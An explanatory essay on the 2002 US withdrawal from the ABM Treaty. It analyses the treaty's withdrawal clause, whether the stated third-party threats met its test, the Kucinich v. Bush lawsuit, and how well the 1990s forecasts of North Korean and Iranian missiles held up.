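# The 2002 US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and third-party threats as grounds for exit

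## What did the ABM Treaty forbid, and how could a party leave it?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against long-range missiles. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on May 26, 1972, and it entered into force that October. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States and Russia continued to treat it as binding. On December 13, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that he had given Russia six months' notice of withdrawal. He cited threats from terrorists and "rogue states", none of them parties to the treaty. Whether those threats were a good reason to leave depends partly on what the two sides gave up in 1972 and on the terms they set for withdrawal.

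### Why two rivals agreed to stay exposed

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile that can carry nuclear warheads from one continent to another. The usual threshold is a range of 5,500 km. The negotiators of 1972 instead required a range greater than the shortest distance between the two mainlands, measured from the American northeast to the Soviet northwest, according to the State Department's analysis for Nixon (1972). An interceptor is a missile built to destroy an incoming missile or warhead. An ABM system consists of interceptors, their launchers and the radars that track the targets.

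In the 1960s neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could stop a large missile attack, so both relied on the threat of retaliation. McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave as US Secretary of Defense, called the US threat "assured destruction", the ability to do unacceptable damage to an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. He said that US forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. He also thought the Soviets needed much the same capability against the United States. The result was mutual vulnerability, in which each rival can badly hurt the other and neither can prevent it. In theory, neither attacks first because doing so would be suicidal.

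Strategists came to fear missile defenses, though they look harmless, because the other side would need more warheads to get through them. If a Soviet defense stopped half of the incoming warheads, the United States would have to send 800 to deliver McNamara's 400. If it stopped three quarters, the United States would have to send 1,600. McNamara also held that planners must assume the worst plausible case, so they would have to plan for these numbers even if the defense only might work that well. A worse possibility was that a defense far too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a surprise strike, which could tempt its owner to strike first.

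McNamara argued that a heavy American defense would push the Soviets to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). The Pentagon was already doing the same. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* put American spending on "penetration aids", devices that help warheads get past a defense, at about $1.2 billion over five or six years. In June 1967 McNamara made his case in person to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit lunch in Glassboro, New Jersey. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

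Five years later it was official policy on both sides. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) quotes Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, telling Congress that a limit on defenses "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems".

Kissinger had thought differently in May 1969, when he advised Nixon that a ban on missile defenses was probably not in the American interest because it would strengthen the Soviet ability to retaliate and might weaken a president's resolve in a crisis. The administration was then planning Safeguard, a twelve-site system meant to stop accidental Soviet launches and the small ICBM force it expected China to build. But the Senate split evenly on funding in August 1969, the vice president had to break the tie, and Congress funded only two sites. Burr's documents show that by January 1971, two members of Kissinger's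 staff considered a bargain with Moscow more important than defense against future Chinese missiles.

China was a third party, which is arms controllers' term for a state or group that an agreement does not bind. So the United States signed the treaty in 1972 expecting that a third party would one day have missiles able to reach it, and accepted that it would have no national defense against them.

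### What the articles barred

The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* gives the full text of the treaty's sixteen articles. In Article I, the central one, each party promises not to build an ABM system that would defend "the territory of its country" or lay a "base" for one. The ban on a base covers preparations for a nationwide defense. The State Department's example was a network of radars, perhaps built for some other purpose, that could later support such a defense.

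Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic ballistic missiles in flight, without specifying who fires them. The treaty therefore banned a nationwide defense against five Chinese missiles as well as one against a thousand Soviet missiles.

Article III made an exception for two defended areas per party, each with a radius of 150 km, one centered on the party's capital and the other around a field of ICBM silos. Each area could hold up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors, and radars were also capped. The centers had to be at least 1,300 km apart so that the two areas could not merge into a regional defense. On the day of signing, the United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers, and the Soviet Union had about 1,618 in operation or under construction. Even if none missed, 100 interceptors would have stopped fewer than one in ten of the American ICBMs, and the United States also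 had missiles on submarines.

Two years later, the *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (Federation of American Scientists, 1974) cut each party's allowance from two areas to one. The Soviets kept Moscow and the Americans kept the missile silos near Grand Forks, North Dakota, though each party could switch areas once. The American site went inactive in 1976, so for most of the treaty's life the United States did not use the defense it was allowed.

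Article V barred the parties from developing, testing or deploying ABM systems that were sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile on land. It also banned launchers that could fire more than one interceptor at a time and machinery for reloading launchers quickly. The treaty was less strict about fixed, land-based systems, and it allowed research on land-based lasers to continue because the Nixon administration was interested in them. But if such technology ever became able to replace interceptors or radars, the two sides would have to discuss and agree on limits.

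Several other articles closed off ways around these limits:

- Article VI prohibits upgrading anti-aircraft missiles to stop strategic missiles, and requires new early-warning radars to sit on the edge of the country and face outward.
- Article IX prohibits giving ABM systems to other states or deploying them abroad.
- Article XII leaves verification to each side's own means, such as satellites, and prohibits both interference with those means and deliberate concealment from them.

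### How the parties could change it

Article XIII of the treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission, a permanent US-Soviet body for questions about compliance. Its listed duties included considering "possible changes in the strategic situation" that affected the treaty, which would seem to cover the emergence of a new missile power. The Commission could also consider proposals to amend the treaty.

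Under Article XIV, either party could propose an amendment at any time, and an agreed amendment took effect once both had ratified it. The parties also had to review the treaty together every five years. The 1974 Protocol changed the central bargain on permitted sites, and the 1977 review concluded that no amendment was needed. After the 1993 review, the Commission spent many sessions on which successor states the treaty bound and where to draw the line between ABM systems and other defenses. A party worried about an outsider could raise the matter through these procedures, but it could not obtain a change that the other party refused.

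### Article XV, the way out

A party could leave the treaty without the other party's consent. Article XV gives the treaty unlimited duration but lets a party withdraw if it concludes that its "supreme interests" are in jeopardy because of "extraordinary events" connected with what the treaty covers. Arms controllers call this kind of provision a supreme-interests clause.

Each party has the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty", and judges for itself whether the conditions for withdrawal hold. Kirgis (2001), in *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*, noted that the treaty has no mechanism for reviewing that judgment. Other lawyers who joined the exchange disagreed about what follows. David Sloss, who had worked on North Korea's 1993 notice of withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) while in the US government, thought the matter purely political.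 Cédric van Assche replied that a court could determine objectively whether any extraordinary events had occurred. Van Assche has a point, since a party can hardly decide that events have jeopardized it if there were no events. But a court needs jurisdiction, and André de Hoogh observed that this would be hard to establish after the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's authority. In practice, a departing party was constrained only by how the other party and everyone else chose to respond.

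The events must be "extraordinary", which the treaty does not define, and they must relate to its subject matter, so a trade dispute would not qualify. They must also "have jeopardized" a party's supreme interests. On a strict reading, a danger that a government merely forecasts is not enough. The history of the near-identical clause in the NPT supports this reading. *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) records that Brazil proposed covering circumstances that "may arise" and "may affect" a state's interests. Brazil got little support, according to *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005) by Bunn and Timerbaev, who both took part in the negotiations.

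The United States read the withdrawal clause more loosely. In a formal statement on May 9, 1972, its delegation warned that US supreme interests "could be jeopardized" if the two sides failed to agree on fuller limits on offensive arms within five years, and that this would be a basis for withdrawal.

A party leaving the ABM Treaty had to give six months' notice, with a statement of the events it regarded as having jeopardized its supreme interests. The statement went only to the other party, whereas the NPT requires one to all parties and to the UN Security Council. The ABM clause descends from Article IV of the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which requires three months' notice and no statement, according to the text in Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament. The US-Russian *Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reductions* (2002) let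 either party leave on three months' notice without any extraordinary events.

Article XV does not specify whose actions the events must involve. The other party need not have broken the treaty, or done anything at all. The article also does not mention states outside the treaty, for a reason that goes back to the test ban talks in Moscow in July 1963. Averell Harriman negotiated for the United States, Lord Hailsham for Britain and Andrei Gromyko for the Soviet Union. The American and British draft listed specific grounds for exit, including nuclear explosions by a state outside the test ban that might endanger a party's security. Gromyko wanted no exit clause. The State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17* reports a session in which Hailsham pointed out that both sides had an outsider in mind, with the Soviets having reservations about France and the Americans about China. In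 *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, Harriman asked for a formula "broad enough to cover all our reservations, particularly testing by China", with no country named.

Washington thought Gromyko's proposed wording, "extraordinary circumstances", was far too broad. *Telegram From the Department of State* objected that it would make the treaty "subject to cancellation on 90 day notice for any reason whatever". Gromyko replied, according to the State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, that broader language would cover nuclear explosions and that everyone present would understand this. The compromise required the events to relate to the treaty's subject matter. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the phrase let both governments hint at outsiders without naming them.

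This is good evidence that the wording, as first drafted, was meant to include the actions of third parties, but weaker evidence of what it was meant to cover in 1972. The State Department told Nixon that clauses like Article XV had become standard, and the only ground for exit that the American delegation put on record was the two parties' own failure to limit offensive arms. Still, if a Chinese nuclear test was related to the subject matter of a test ban, it is hard to see why a third party's ICBM would be unrelated to a treaty about defenses against ICBMs. A terrorist attack that involves no missile fits the wording less well. Whether the American notice of 2001 met the treaty's requirement depends on the particular events cited.

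General treaty law also allowed a party to leave, but on much narrower grounds. Kirgis explained that a state may leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances only if, among other conditions, the parties did not foresee the change. Article XV has no such condition. An American government would have struggled to call third-party missiles unforeseen, because Nixon's White House had planned a whole defense system around future Chinese missiles.

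The same question about outsiders now comes up for AI. Under the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rival states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Some people propose that the rivals agree to keep their AI data centers open to attack so that the threat stays credible. No such agreement exists, but if one did, a data center left open to a rival could also be open to terrorists and smaller states that were not parties to the agreement.

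## What reasons did the United States give, and did they meet the treaty's test?

The American ambassador in Moscow, Alexander Vershbow, delivered the notice of withdrawal at 4:30 a.m. Washington time on December 13, 2001, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus received the same text later that morning because they had signed memoranda in 1997 tying them to the treaty. Bush announced the decision in the White House Rose Garden at 9:58 a.m. The notice has five paragraphs, and only one describes the events that the United States said had jeopardized its supreme interests.

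### The notice, step by step

The full text is in the State Department's *U.S. Diplomatic Notes on ABM Treaty* (2001). The argument runs as follows:

1. The Soviet Union ceased to exist in 1991, and American relations with Russia are now "cooperative rather than adversarial".
2. Since 1972 "a number of state and non-state entities" have acquired weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical or biological weapons) or are trying to.
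3. Some of them are prepared to use these weapons against the United States, as "has recently been demonstrated".
4. A number of states are developing ballistic missiles, including long-range ones, to deliver such weapons.
5. The United States must therefore develop, test and deploy missile defenses for its own territory, its forces abroad and its allies.

A friendlier Russia makes the United States safer, so it is not a ground for withdrawal. Still, the two countries accepted mutual vulnerability as enemies, and if the enmity has gone, so has much of the reason for the bargain and much of the danger in ending it. When Bush made this kind of case in May 2001, Kirgis thought he was preparing to claim a fundamental change of circumstances under general treaty law. By August, John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, was citing Article XV instead. The paragraph on Russia may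 be left over from the earlier approach.

The claim about a recent demonstration is the weakest in the notice. Read literally, it means that someone had shown a readiness to use weapons of mass destruction against the United States. The September 11 hijackers, however, used airliners. The anthrax letters of that autumn were a biological attack, but investigators did not yet know who had sent them, and the FBI later concluded that an American scientist had.

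The claims about weapons and missiles are each true enough, but together they don't show that any one enemy threatened the United States with a missile attack. The terrorists who had just attacked the country had no missiles, and the governments developing long-range missiles had not attacked it. A missile defense is useful against an enemy that has a warhead, a missile to carry it and the will to fire. The State Department did not identify any state or group with all three. It named no threatening country, not even North Korea or Iran. The omission was probably ordinary diplomacy, like the reluctance to name China in the test ban treaty of 1963, but it left Russia with nothing specific to dispute.

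Bush (2001), in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, named no threatening country either. The notice attributes missile programs only to states, but Bush said that terrorists and some of their supporters also "seek the ability to deliver death and destruction to our doorstep via missile", though he gave no example. He also said that the greatest threats to the United States and Russia came from terrorists "who strike without warning" and from rogue states seeking weapons of mass destruction.

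Seven months earlier he had described a different danger. In *Remarks at the National Defense University*, a speech of May 1 that mentioned no terrorist group, Bush (2001) said that the most urgent threat came from "a small number of missiles" in the hands of "some of the world's least responsible states". He thought these governments wanted missiles mainly for blackmail, to frighten their neighbors and to keep the United States from helping its friends. His one example was Saddam Hussein. The world had driven Iraq out of Kuwait after its 1990 invasion, and Bush asked his listeners to imagine the same crisis with an Iraqi leader able to threaten nuclear attack.

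Between May and December, the main danger the United States cited changed from blackmail by governments to attack without warning by terrorists or rogue states. The proposed remedy stayed the same, since Bush had already said in May that the United States had to "move beyond the constraints of the 30-year-old ABM Treaty".

### What the administration wanted before September 11

Some Americans had wanted to leave the treaty for years. At a Heritage Foundation event, *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*, the host recalled that a study group at the conservative think tank had in 1995 recommended overturning the treaty. The guests included Robert Joseph, who had been the main official for the subject on Bush's National Security Council staff.

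Rusten (2010), in *U.S. Withdrawal from the Antiballistic Missile Treaty*, a case study for the National Defense University, traces the decision inside the government back to a presidential directive of February 2001, seven months before September 11. Vice President Dick Cheney, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and Bolton wanted to withdraw. Secretary of State Colin Powell did not think the testing program required withdrawal yet. Rusten judges that by May 1 the president's missile defense plans made withdrawal very likely.

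Bush said in his May 2001 speech that "several months ago" he had asked Rumsfeld to examine "all available technologies and basing modes", and that systems at sea or on aircraft looked promising. Article V of the treaty barred the United States from developing or testing either kind, so Bush had asked for options that he could not pursue very far while the treaty lasted.

The most telling evidence is Bolton's position in August, before the September 11 attacks. Kirgis recorded at the time that Bolton had indicated the United States might withdraw under Article XV if Russia did not agree to modify the treaty within months. A government can't threaten to use a clause about extraordinary events unless it thinks it already has some or will find some in time, so Bolton must have had something other than the attacks in mind.

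The public case changed quickly after the attacks. *The President's News Conference With President Vladimir Putin of Russia in Shanghai* (2001), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, records what Bush and Putin told reporters when they met on October 21. Bush said he had called the treaty "outmoded and outdated" in June. He now said September 11 had made it "clearer than ever" that the treaty was outdated, and added that he believed it was dangerous.

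The two presidents had finished a private talk ten minutes earlier. The American record of it, the White House's *Meeting with Russian President Vladimir Putin* (2001), was secret until 2025. In the talk, Bush pressed for a new agreement and warned that he "could go alone". While discussing cuts to nuclear arsenals, he said that terrorists with weapons of mass destruction would be a threat. But he did not mention a missile attack by terrorists or by a small state, which was the leading argument in the public case. Perhaps he saw no need to, since the two men had already discussed the treaty several times.

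The administration kept returning to the issue of testing that autumn. Powell and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, both made clear after Shanghai that the main issue was to keep the treaty from limiting missile defense tests, as Boese reported in *U.S., Russia Still Seeking Common Ground on Missile Defense*. Four days after the summit, the Pentagon announced it had put off some test activities because they might have violated the treaty. Joseph Biden, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, thought the program could go ahead without a violation, and Russian officials suggested that the treaty allowed more than Washington supposed.

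Putin telephoned the Oval Office on November 8 to prepare for his visit to Texas, in a call that lasted fifteen minutes according to the White House's *Telcon with President Putin of Russia* (2001). Meduza's *We speak of our friendship* (2026), an article by the Russian news outlet on the declassified transcripts, describes two options that Bush gave him. The United States could test freely despite the treaty and share information with Moscow, or, if Russia objected, Bush's "only option" would be to withdraw. The first option would have left the treaty formally in force. That is hard to reconcile with the view that unnamed states and terrorists had made the treaty itself intolerable, though free testing could also have been a first step toward a national missile defense.

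*Rumsfeld Says ABM Withdrawal Is Right Move* (Garamone, 2001) reports that even on the day of the announcement, Rumsfeld defended the withdrawal as a way to test systems against terrorists and rogue states. Ackerman (2002), a lawyer who reviewed the episode for Congress, wrote an opening sentence that attributes the withdrawal to the treaty's constraints on testing and does not mention third parties.

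Politicians and analysts disagreed about how much the treaty hindered testing. The Arms Control Association reported that a group of senators who urged Bush to withdraw told him no "plausible" agreement with Russia could permit full testing and keep the treaty intact. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense and Cooperation Must Top the Agenda at the Bush-Putin Summit* argued that nobody could draft a narrow exemption for a program whose design the administration had not yet chosen. This is a fair point, but a program without a design may also be years from needing an exemption. The Acronym Institute quoted Thomas Daschle, the Senate majority leader, calling the loss of the treaty "a high price to pay" for testing that was "not required this early". Senator Jack Reed said in June 2002 that the technologies that would have broken the treaty were "mere concepts", according to the Arms Control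 Association.

The record shows that Bush wanted to leave the treaty before he cited terrorists as a reason, but it doesn't show that his stated grounds were insincere. He had been warning about small states' missiles since May at the latest, and he could believe in that threat while also disliking the treaty for other reasons.

### The case for acting early, and Putin's doubt

The best argument for the withdrawal, which Bush only hinted at, is that a missile defense may take longer to build than the missile it is meant to stop. A defense takes years to design, test and build, and a hostile government will hide what it can of its missile program. The Rumsfeld Commission, a panel that Congress had created to assess the missile threat, warned in 1998 that North Korea or Iran might need only about five years from the decision to build a missile. If a defense takes eight years, a president who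 starts work on the day the other government decides will leave the country undefended for three years. If he waits for a test flight in the fifth year, the gap grows to eight.

The treaty made the problem worse for defenses at sea, on aircraft or in space, because their development could not start until the United States had withdrawn, and withdrawal took another six months.

The second part of the argument explains why retaliation might not be enough. Bush said in May that many of the tyrants he had in mind "care little for the lives of their own people". That alone isn't very convincing, since a tyrant usually cares a good deal about his own life. His Kuwait example is better, because a government can benefit from having a missile without firing it. If an American president thought there was even a 5 percent chance that Iraq would destroy a city in response to an invasion, he might well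 decide not to help Kuwait. A defense that would probably stop a handful of missiles makes that threat less frightening. And if Russia is no longer an enemy, building a defense that turns out to be unnecessary seems to risk only wasted money, while lacking a necessary one could lead to the destruction of a city.

Biden answered that a missile has a "return address", so any government that fired one would know that the United States would annihilate it. This is a good reply to the fear of a surprise attack but a weaker one to the fear of blackmail, which depends on each side's doubts about how far the other will go. According to Boese, in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*, Biden and Senator Carl Levin also pointed out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, ranked a long-range missile attack as the "least likely" threat to American security.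 An unlikely attack may still be worth defending against if it would be terrible enough, but the senators worried that missile defense would take attention and money from more likely dangers.

A more serious problem is that the argument from timing would justify leaving at almost any time, even the day after signing. Defenses take years to develop, and there is nearly always some government that might build a dangerous weapon before they are ready. The argument needs evidence that a particular threat is coming, and the US notice contained very little.

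At the Shanghai news conference, Putin said that he agreed with many of Bush's positions, but that it "would be difficult" for him to agree that terrorists could capture intercontinental missiles and use them. He was surely right. An ICBM is a very large machine kept in a guarded silo or on a guarded vehicle, and launching it requires a trained crew and authority. A group that somehow got hold of a nuclear warhead would have easier ways to deliver it, such as the planes and ships Reed suggested.

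Bush's wording in Shanghai was a little more careful than the idea Putin rejected. He spoke of terrorists "who might acquire weapons of mass destruction to be delivered by ballistic missiles", which could include cases where a sympathetic government supplied or fired the missile. But in those cases the threat comes from an identifiable government with territory, and mentioning terrorists adds little to the argument Bush had made in May.

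In December Putin went further. In a *Financial Times* interview on the day of his televised response to the withdrawal, he called the American rationale "unconvincing". According to Boese, Putin said that no terrorist group or rogue state had a strategic ballistic missile or would probably ever get one. This prediction was safe for terrorist groups but much riskier for states, because it depended on what North Korea and Iran would go on to build.

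### How the notice measures up to Article XV

The United States met the treaty's procedural conditions. It notified the other party and three more states, included a statement, though a vague one, of the events behind its decision, and waited the full six months, until June 13, 2002.

Whether the reasons met the treaty's substantive test is harder to judge, because Article XV requires "extraordinary events" and most of what the State Department described is a trend. Weapons and missiles had been spreading for the 29 years since the treaty entered into force, much as Washington had expected in 1972. The United States could have cited a more definite event in its notice, such as North Korea's launch of a three-stage rocket over Japan in August 1998. The September 11 attacks, however, were clearly extraordinary.

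The events must also relate to the treaty's subject matter. The missile programs of other states clearly do, but the hijacking of airliners does not, and no missile defense would have stopped it. A terrorist group's search for a nuclear or biological weapon relates to the treaty only if the group means to put the weapon on a long-range missile. The hijackings were the most clearly extraordinary event, but they had nothing to do with missiles. The missile programs were relevant, but they had been developing gradually for years, which makes them harder to call extraordinary.

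The treaty also requires that the events "have jeopardized" a party's supreme interests. The notice uses the present tense to describe groups and states that are "actively seeking" weapons and "are developing" missiles. The State Department first wrote that these events "jeopardize" American interests. Two sentences later, it switched to the treaty's wording, "have jeopardized", without adding any new fact.

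A defender of the notice could reasonably reply that to jeopardize something is to put it at risk, which happens before any harm does. A hostile government with a half-built ICBM has arguably put American cities at risk already. This is the legal form of the argument from timing, and it gets weaker the further the missile is from flying. The notice contained no information about how far that was in 2001.

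The survival of American cities is undoubtedly a supreme interest, but whether the threats were serious enough to jeopardize it was disputed. Biden said on the day before the announcement that he did not think they were. He also conceded that this would make a "nice legal argument" with little chance of stopping the president.

On a strict reading, the notice probably fails the treaty's test. Its best ground is the development of long-range missiles by other states, but the State Department did not name a country, date or missile. The department could have written a stronger notice from the same facts. On the looser reading that Kirgis and Sloss favored, the missing details hardly matter, because a party may withdraw "if it decides" that the conditions hold, and the United States had decided that they did.

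Lawyers who accepted the notice did not examine it closely. Kirgis thought Bush had apparently relied on September 11 and older worries about terrorist missile attacks. Wachtel, in *Revisiting Goldwater v. Carter*, written while he was a law student at Duke University, found it "sufficient to assume" that September 11 would let the government make the necessary showing. Both accounts rest the case on terrorism, the reason that least fits the treaty's subject matter. Neither explains how an attack with airliners relates to a treaty about missile defense.

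In August 2001, before the United States gave notice, De Hoogh compared its position with North Korea's. When North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the NPT under a nearly identical clause, the United States, Britain and Russia questioned whether its reasons were extraordinary events related to that treaty, and the UN Security Council called on it to reconsider. De Hoogh asked why the most powerful state in the world should be able to claim extraordinary events when the threats to its security were obviously less serious than those to a small state. Sloss replied that, as far as he could remember, nobody had challenged North Korea's legal right to leave or to judge its own supreme interests. He said the pressure on North Korea had been political, and he thought Russia should put the same kind of pressure on the United States.

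Sloss has the stronger argument on the wording. But any government can use his reading, including those the United States wants to keep in their treaties. Kirgis wrote in December that if Russia ended up accepting the American justification, the stated grounds might become a precedent for leaving other arms control treaties with similar clauses. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake but, according to Wachtel, did not challenge its legality. A government that wants to leave such a treaty can therefore point to a case in which a short statement about unnamed third parties was enough.

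### Kucinich v. Bush

The one attempt to stop the withdrawal in court was about whether the president could leave a treaty without asking Congress, not whether his reasons met the treaty's test. On June 6, 2002, Representative Dennis Kucinich of Ohio offered a House resolution calling on Bush to seek congressional approval. The Speaker ruled that the House could not consider it at that time, and members voted 254 to 169 to set aside an appeal against the ruling. On June 11, two days before the treaty ended, Kucinich and a group of colleagues sued. They argued that the Constitution makes treaties part of the "supreme law of the land", so a president cannot end one alone, just as he cannot repeal a statute alone.

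Federal district judge Bates dismissed *Kucinich v. Bush* on December 30, 2002, on two grounds, without deciding who was right.

The first was standing, the rule that a person who sues must have suffered an injury of his own. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) the Supreme Court had refused to hear members of Congress who complained that a new law reduced the power of Congress as a whole. Bates thought the 32 plaintiffs had the same sort of complaint, one that every other member shared equally. They had voted against setting aside Kucinich's appeal and lost, and neither the House nor Congress had authorized them to sue on its behalf. They could also put pressure on Bush through Congress, which could refuse to pay for missile defenses, ban them, reject his nominees in the Senate or, as a last resort, impeach him.

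The second ground was that ending a treaty is a "political question", which American courts leave to the president and Congress. Bates relied on *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), in which members of Congress had challenged President Jimmy Carter's decision to end a defense treaty with Taiwan. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed, but only four of the nine justices called it a political question. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought the courts should wait until Congress and the president had reached an impasse. Bates admitted that *Goldwater* had no clearly binding holding, but he followed the four justices because he found their opinion "instructive and compelling".

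Wachtel objected that the members had lost more than influence, because Bush had never asked for their consent and they therefore had no vote on ending the treaty. Wachtel thought this was personal enough to count as an injury. He has a point about the June 6 vote, which was about procedure, but Bates was right that Congress had other ways to act. On the day the treaty ended, Bush called on Congress in a White House statement (2002) to approve all the money he had requested for missile defense, and a majority that objected to the withdrawal could have refused.

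The plaintiffs decided in January 2003 not to appeal, according to the Arms Control Association. They had never asked the court to decide whether the events in the notice were extraordinary, related to missile defense, or a danger to American supreme interests, and no other court took up those questions. Ackerman's Congressional Research Service report, *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2002), concludes that Bush ended the treaty "in accordance with the terms of the treaty". Ackerman quoted the conditions in Article XV and the reasons in the notice but did not compare the two.

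## Did the missile threat from North Korea and Iran arrive as forecast?

The notice of withdrawal named no country, but American officials had been arguing about North Korea, Iran and Iraq since 1995. Of the three, only North Korea has successfully tested an ICBM, first in July 2017, fifteen years after the treaty ended. How accurate the 1990s forecasts were depends a lot on what each one measured.

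### Three forecasts of three different things

The least alarming forecast was *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995), by the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies. The Council predicted that no country beyond the major declared nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to threaten the 48 contiguous states or Canada within 15 years. The prediction did not cover Alaska and Hawaii. The Council thought the Taepodong-2, a missile North Korea was developing, might reach parts of both states, and expected it to enter service between 2000 and 2005. North Korea might also have a missile with a range of 8,000 to 10,000 km by 2010, but only if its program was more aggressive than the analysts thought likely and moved faster than they thought possible.

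Many in Congress disliked the estimate. Senator Arlen Specter opened a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing by saying that some in the Clinton administration had used it to put off a missile defense, and that some critics suspected politics had shaped it. The GAO's *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996) made a more careful criticism, that the Council had stated its main judgment with "100 percent certainty", which was more than its own caveats and the gaps in intelligence could support.

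In his 2003 article *Rumsfeld Reprise?*, Thielmann recalls that a review led by former CIA director Robert Gates left the intelligence agencies' judgments mostly intact. Republicans in Congress then secured a second panel, chaired by future defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld, and chose six of its nine members.

The Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary of the Report* (1998), dated July 15, said that a country with a well-developed industry based on the Scud, a Soviet short-range missile, could fly an ICBM within about five years of deciding to build one, but it gave no calendar year for a new missile's arrival. The commissioners put North Korea and Iran in this group and gave Iraq ten years, because UN controls had set its industry back. They warned that the United States might not learn of a country's decision for several of those years.

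The commissioners reached these numbers by asking how much work remained before a first flight, whereas analysts normally worked forward from what they knew a program had achieved. The commissioners admitted that this meant extrapolating "beyond what the hard evidence at hand unequivocally supports", but argued that the normal method had run two to eight years behind the real programs. Their best example was North Korea's Nodong, a missile with a range of 1,300 km. The North Koreans had put it into service after what looked like a single successful test, long before the US government noticed.

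In the third forecast, *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999), the National Intelligence Council now projected that by 2015 the United States would most likely face ICBMs from North Korea, probably from Iran and possibly from Iraq, as well as from Russia and China.

| Forecast | What it dated | Territory at risk | North Korea | Iran | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
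| National Intelligence Council, 1995 | A missile in service | 48 states and Canada | None by 2010 | None by 2010 | None by 2010 |
| Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | Years from a decision to build | All 50 states | About 5 | About 5 | 10 |
| National Intelligence Council, 1999 | A first flight test | United States, with Alaska and Hawaii | Probably 1999 | Analysts split, from "likely before 2010" to under even odds by 2015 | Analysts split, from "likely before 2015" to "unlikely before 2015" |

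### How the threat moved closer on paper

Between 1995 and 1999 the National Intelligence Council changed its milestone from when a missile would be in service to when it would first fly. It reasoned that a small state would not run the long test programs of the Cold War, and that one or two missiles might be enough to frighten an enemy. The Council acknowledged that the new milestone produced dates "a few years earlier" than the old one.

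In the Council's 1995 figures, one group of analysts thought the Taepodong-2 might fly in 1996 and enter service by 2000. Another expected no flight before 2000 and no working missile before 2005. On either estimate, dating the threat from the first flight instead of entry into service moves it about four or five years earlier, even though North Korea is building the missile no faster.

Two other changes had a similar effect. The Council now counted Alaska and Hawaii, which are easier for North Korea to reach than the other states. It also gave prominence to missiles that could carry only a light load, enough for a chemical or biological weapon but not an early nuclear one. Some of its analysts objected that stressing what countries "could" develop gave too much credence to developments that might prove implausible, and the Council printed their objection in its preface.

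Thielmann, who had run the State Department office that followed missile programs, thought the Council had lowered its threshold to placate Republican critics. He also complained that the new milestone was unclear, including whether a failed test counted and whether a government would trust a missile that had worked once. But some people wary of alarmism admired the estimate. The Carnegie Endowment's *Ballistic Missile Threat Evolves* (1999), published the day after the estimate's release, called it "sober, balanced" and expressed concern that politicians would ignore its more important findings.

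The new milestone is easy to defend, because a president facing a hostile government with one tested ICBM can't assume that the second will fail. But a reader who compared the 1995 and 1999 forecasts would have thought that North Korea and Iran had greatly sped up their missile programs, when much of the difference came from the change of milestone.

Loose use of "long-range" made this worse. Spencer (1999) wrote in *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat*, a Heritage Foundation paper, that six nations had tested "long-range ballistic missiles" in 18 months. The Council's list of tests over the same period included Pakistani, Iranian and Indian missiles with ranges of about 2,000 km or less, far too short to reach the United States from those countries.

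### The launch of August 31, 1998

Less than seven weeks after the Rumsfeld Commission reported, North Korea launched a Taepodong-1 over Japan. American analysts had known about the rocket for years and believed it was a two-stage, medium-range missile, but this one had a third stage and carried a small satellite. The first two stages seem to have worked and separated properly. The third failed while its engine was burning, and the satellite never reached orbit.

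The rocket was close to useless as a weapon. The National Intelligence Council estimated that if North Korea fixed the third stage and added a casing that could survive reentry, the casing would take up about two thirds of the payload, leaving too little for an early nuclear weapon. The rocket might then carry some chemical or biological agent to the United States, but it would probably miss even a large city. According to Thielmann, critics called this hypothetical weapon the "golf ball of death". The Council thought North Korea was unlikely to turn the rocket into an ICBM and would prefer the bigger Taepodong-2.

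The launch mattered politically because it made the commission more credible. Its nine prominent members had just warned unanimously that a hostile state could surprise the United States, and the agencies did not know about the rocket's third stage until it flew. North Korea had also shown that it could separate the stages of a large rocket in flight, one of the harder steps toward an ICBM. Thielmann wrote that the report and the launch together made a "political tidal wave" that eventually swept away the ABM Treaty.

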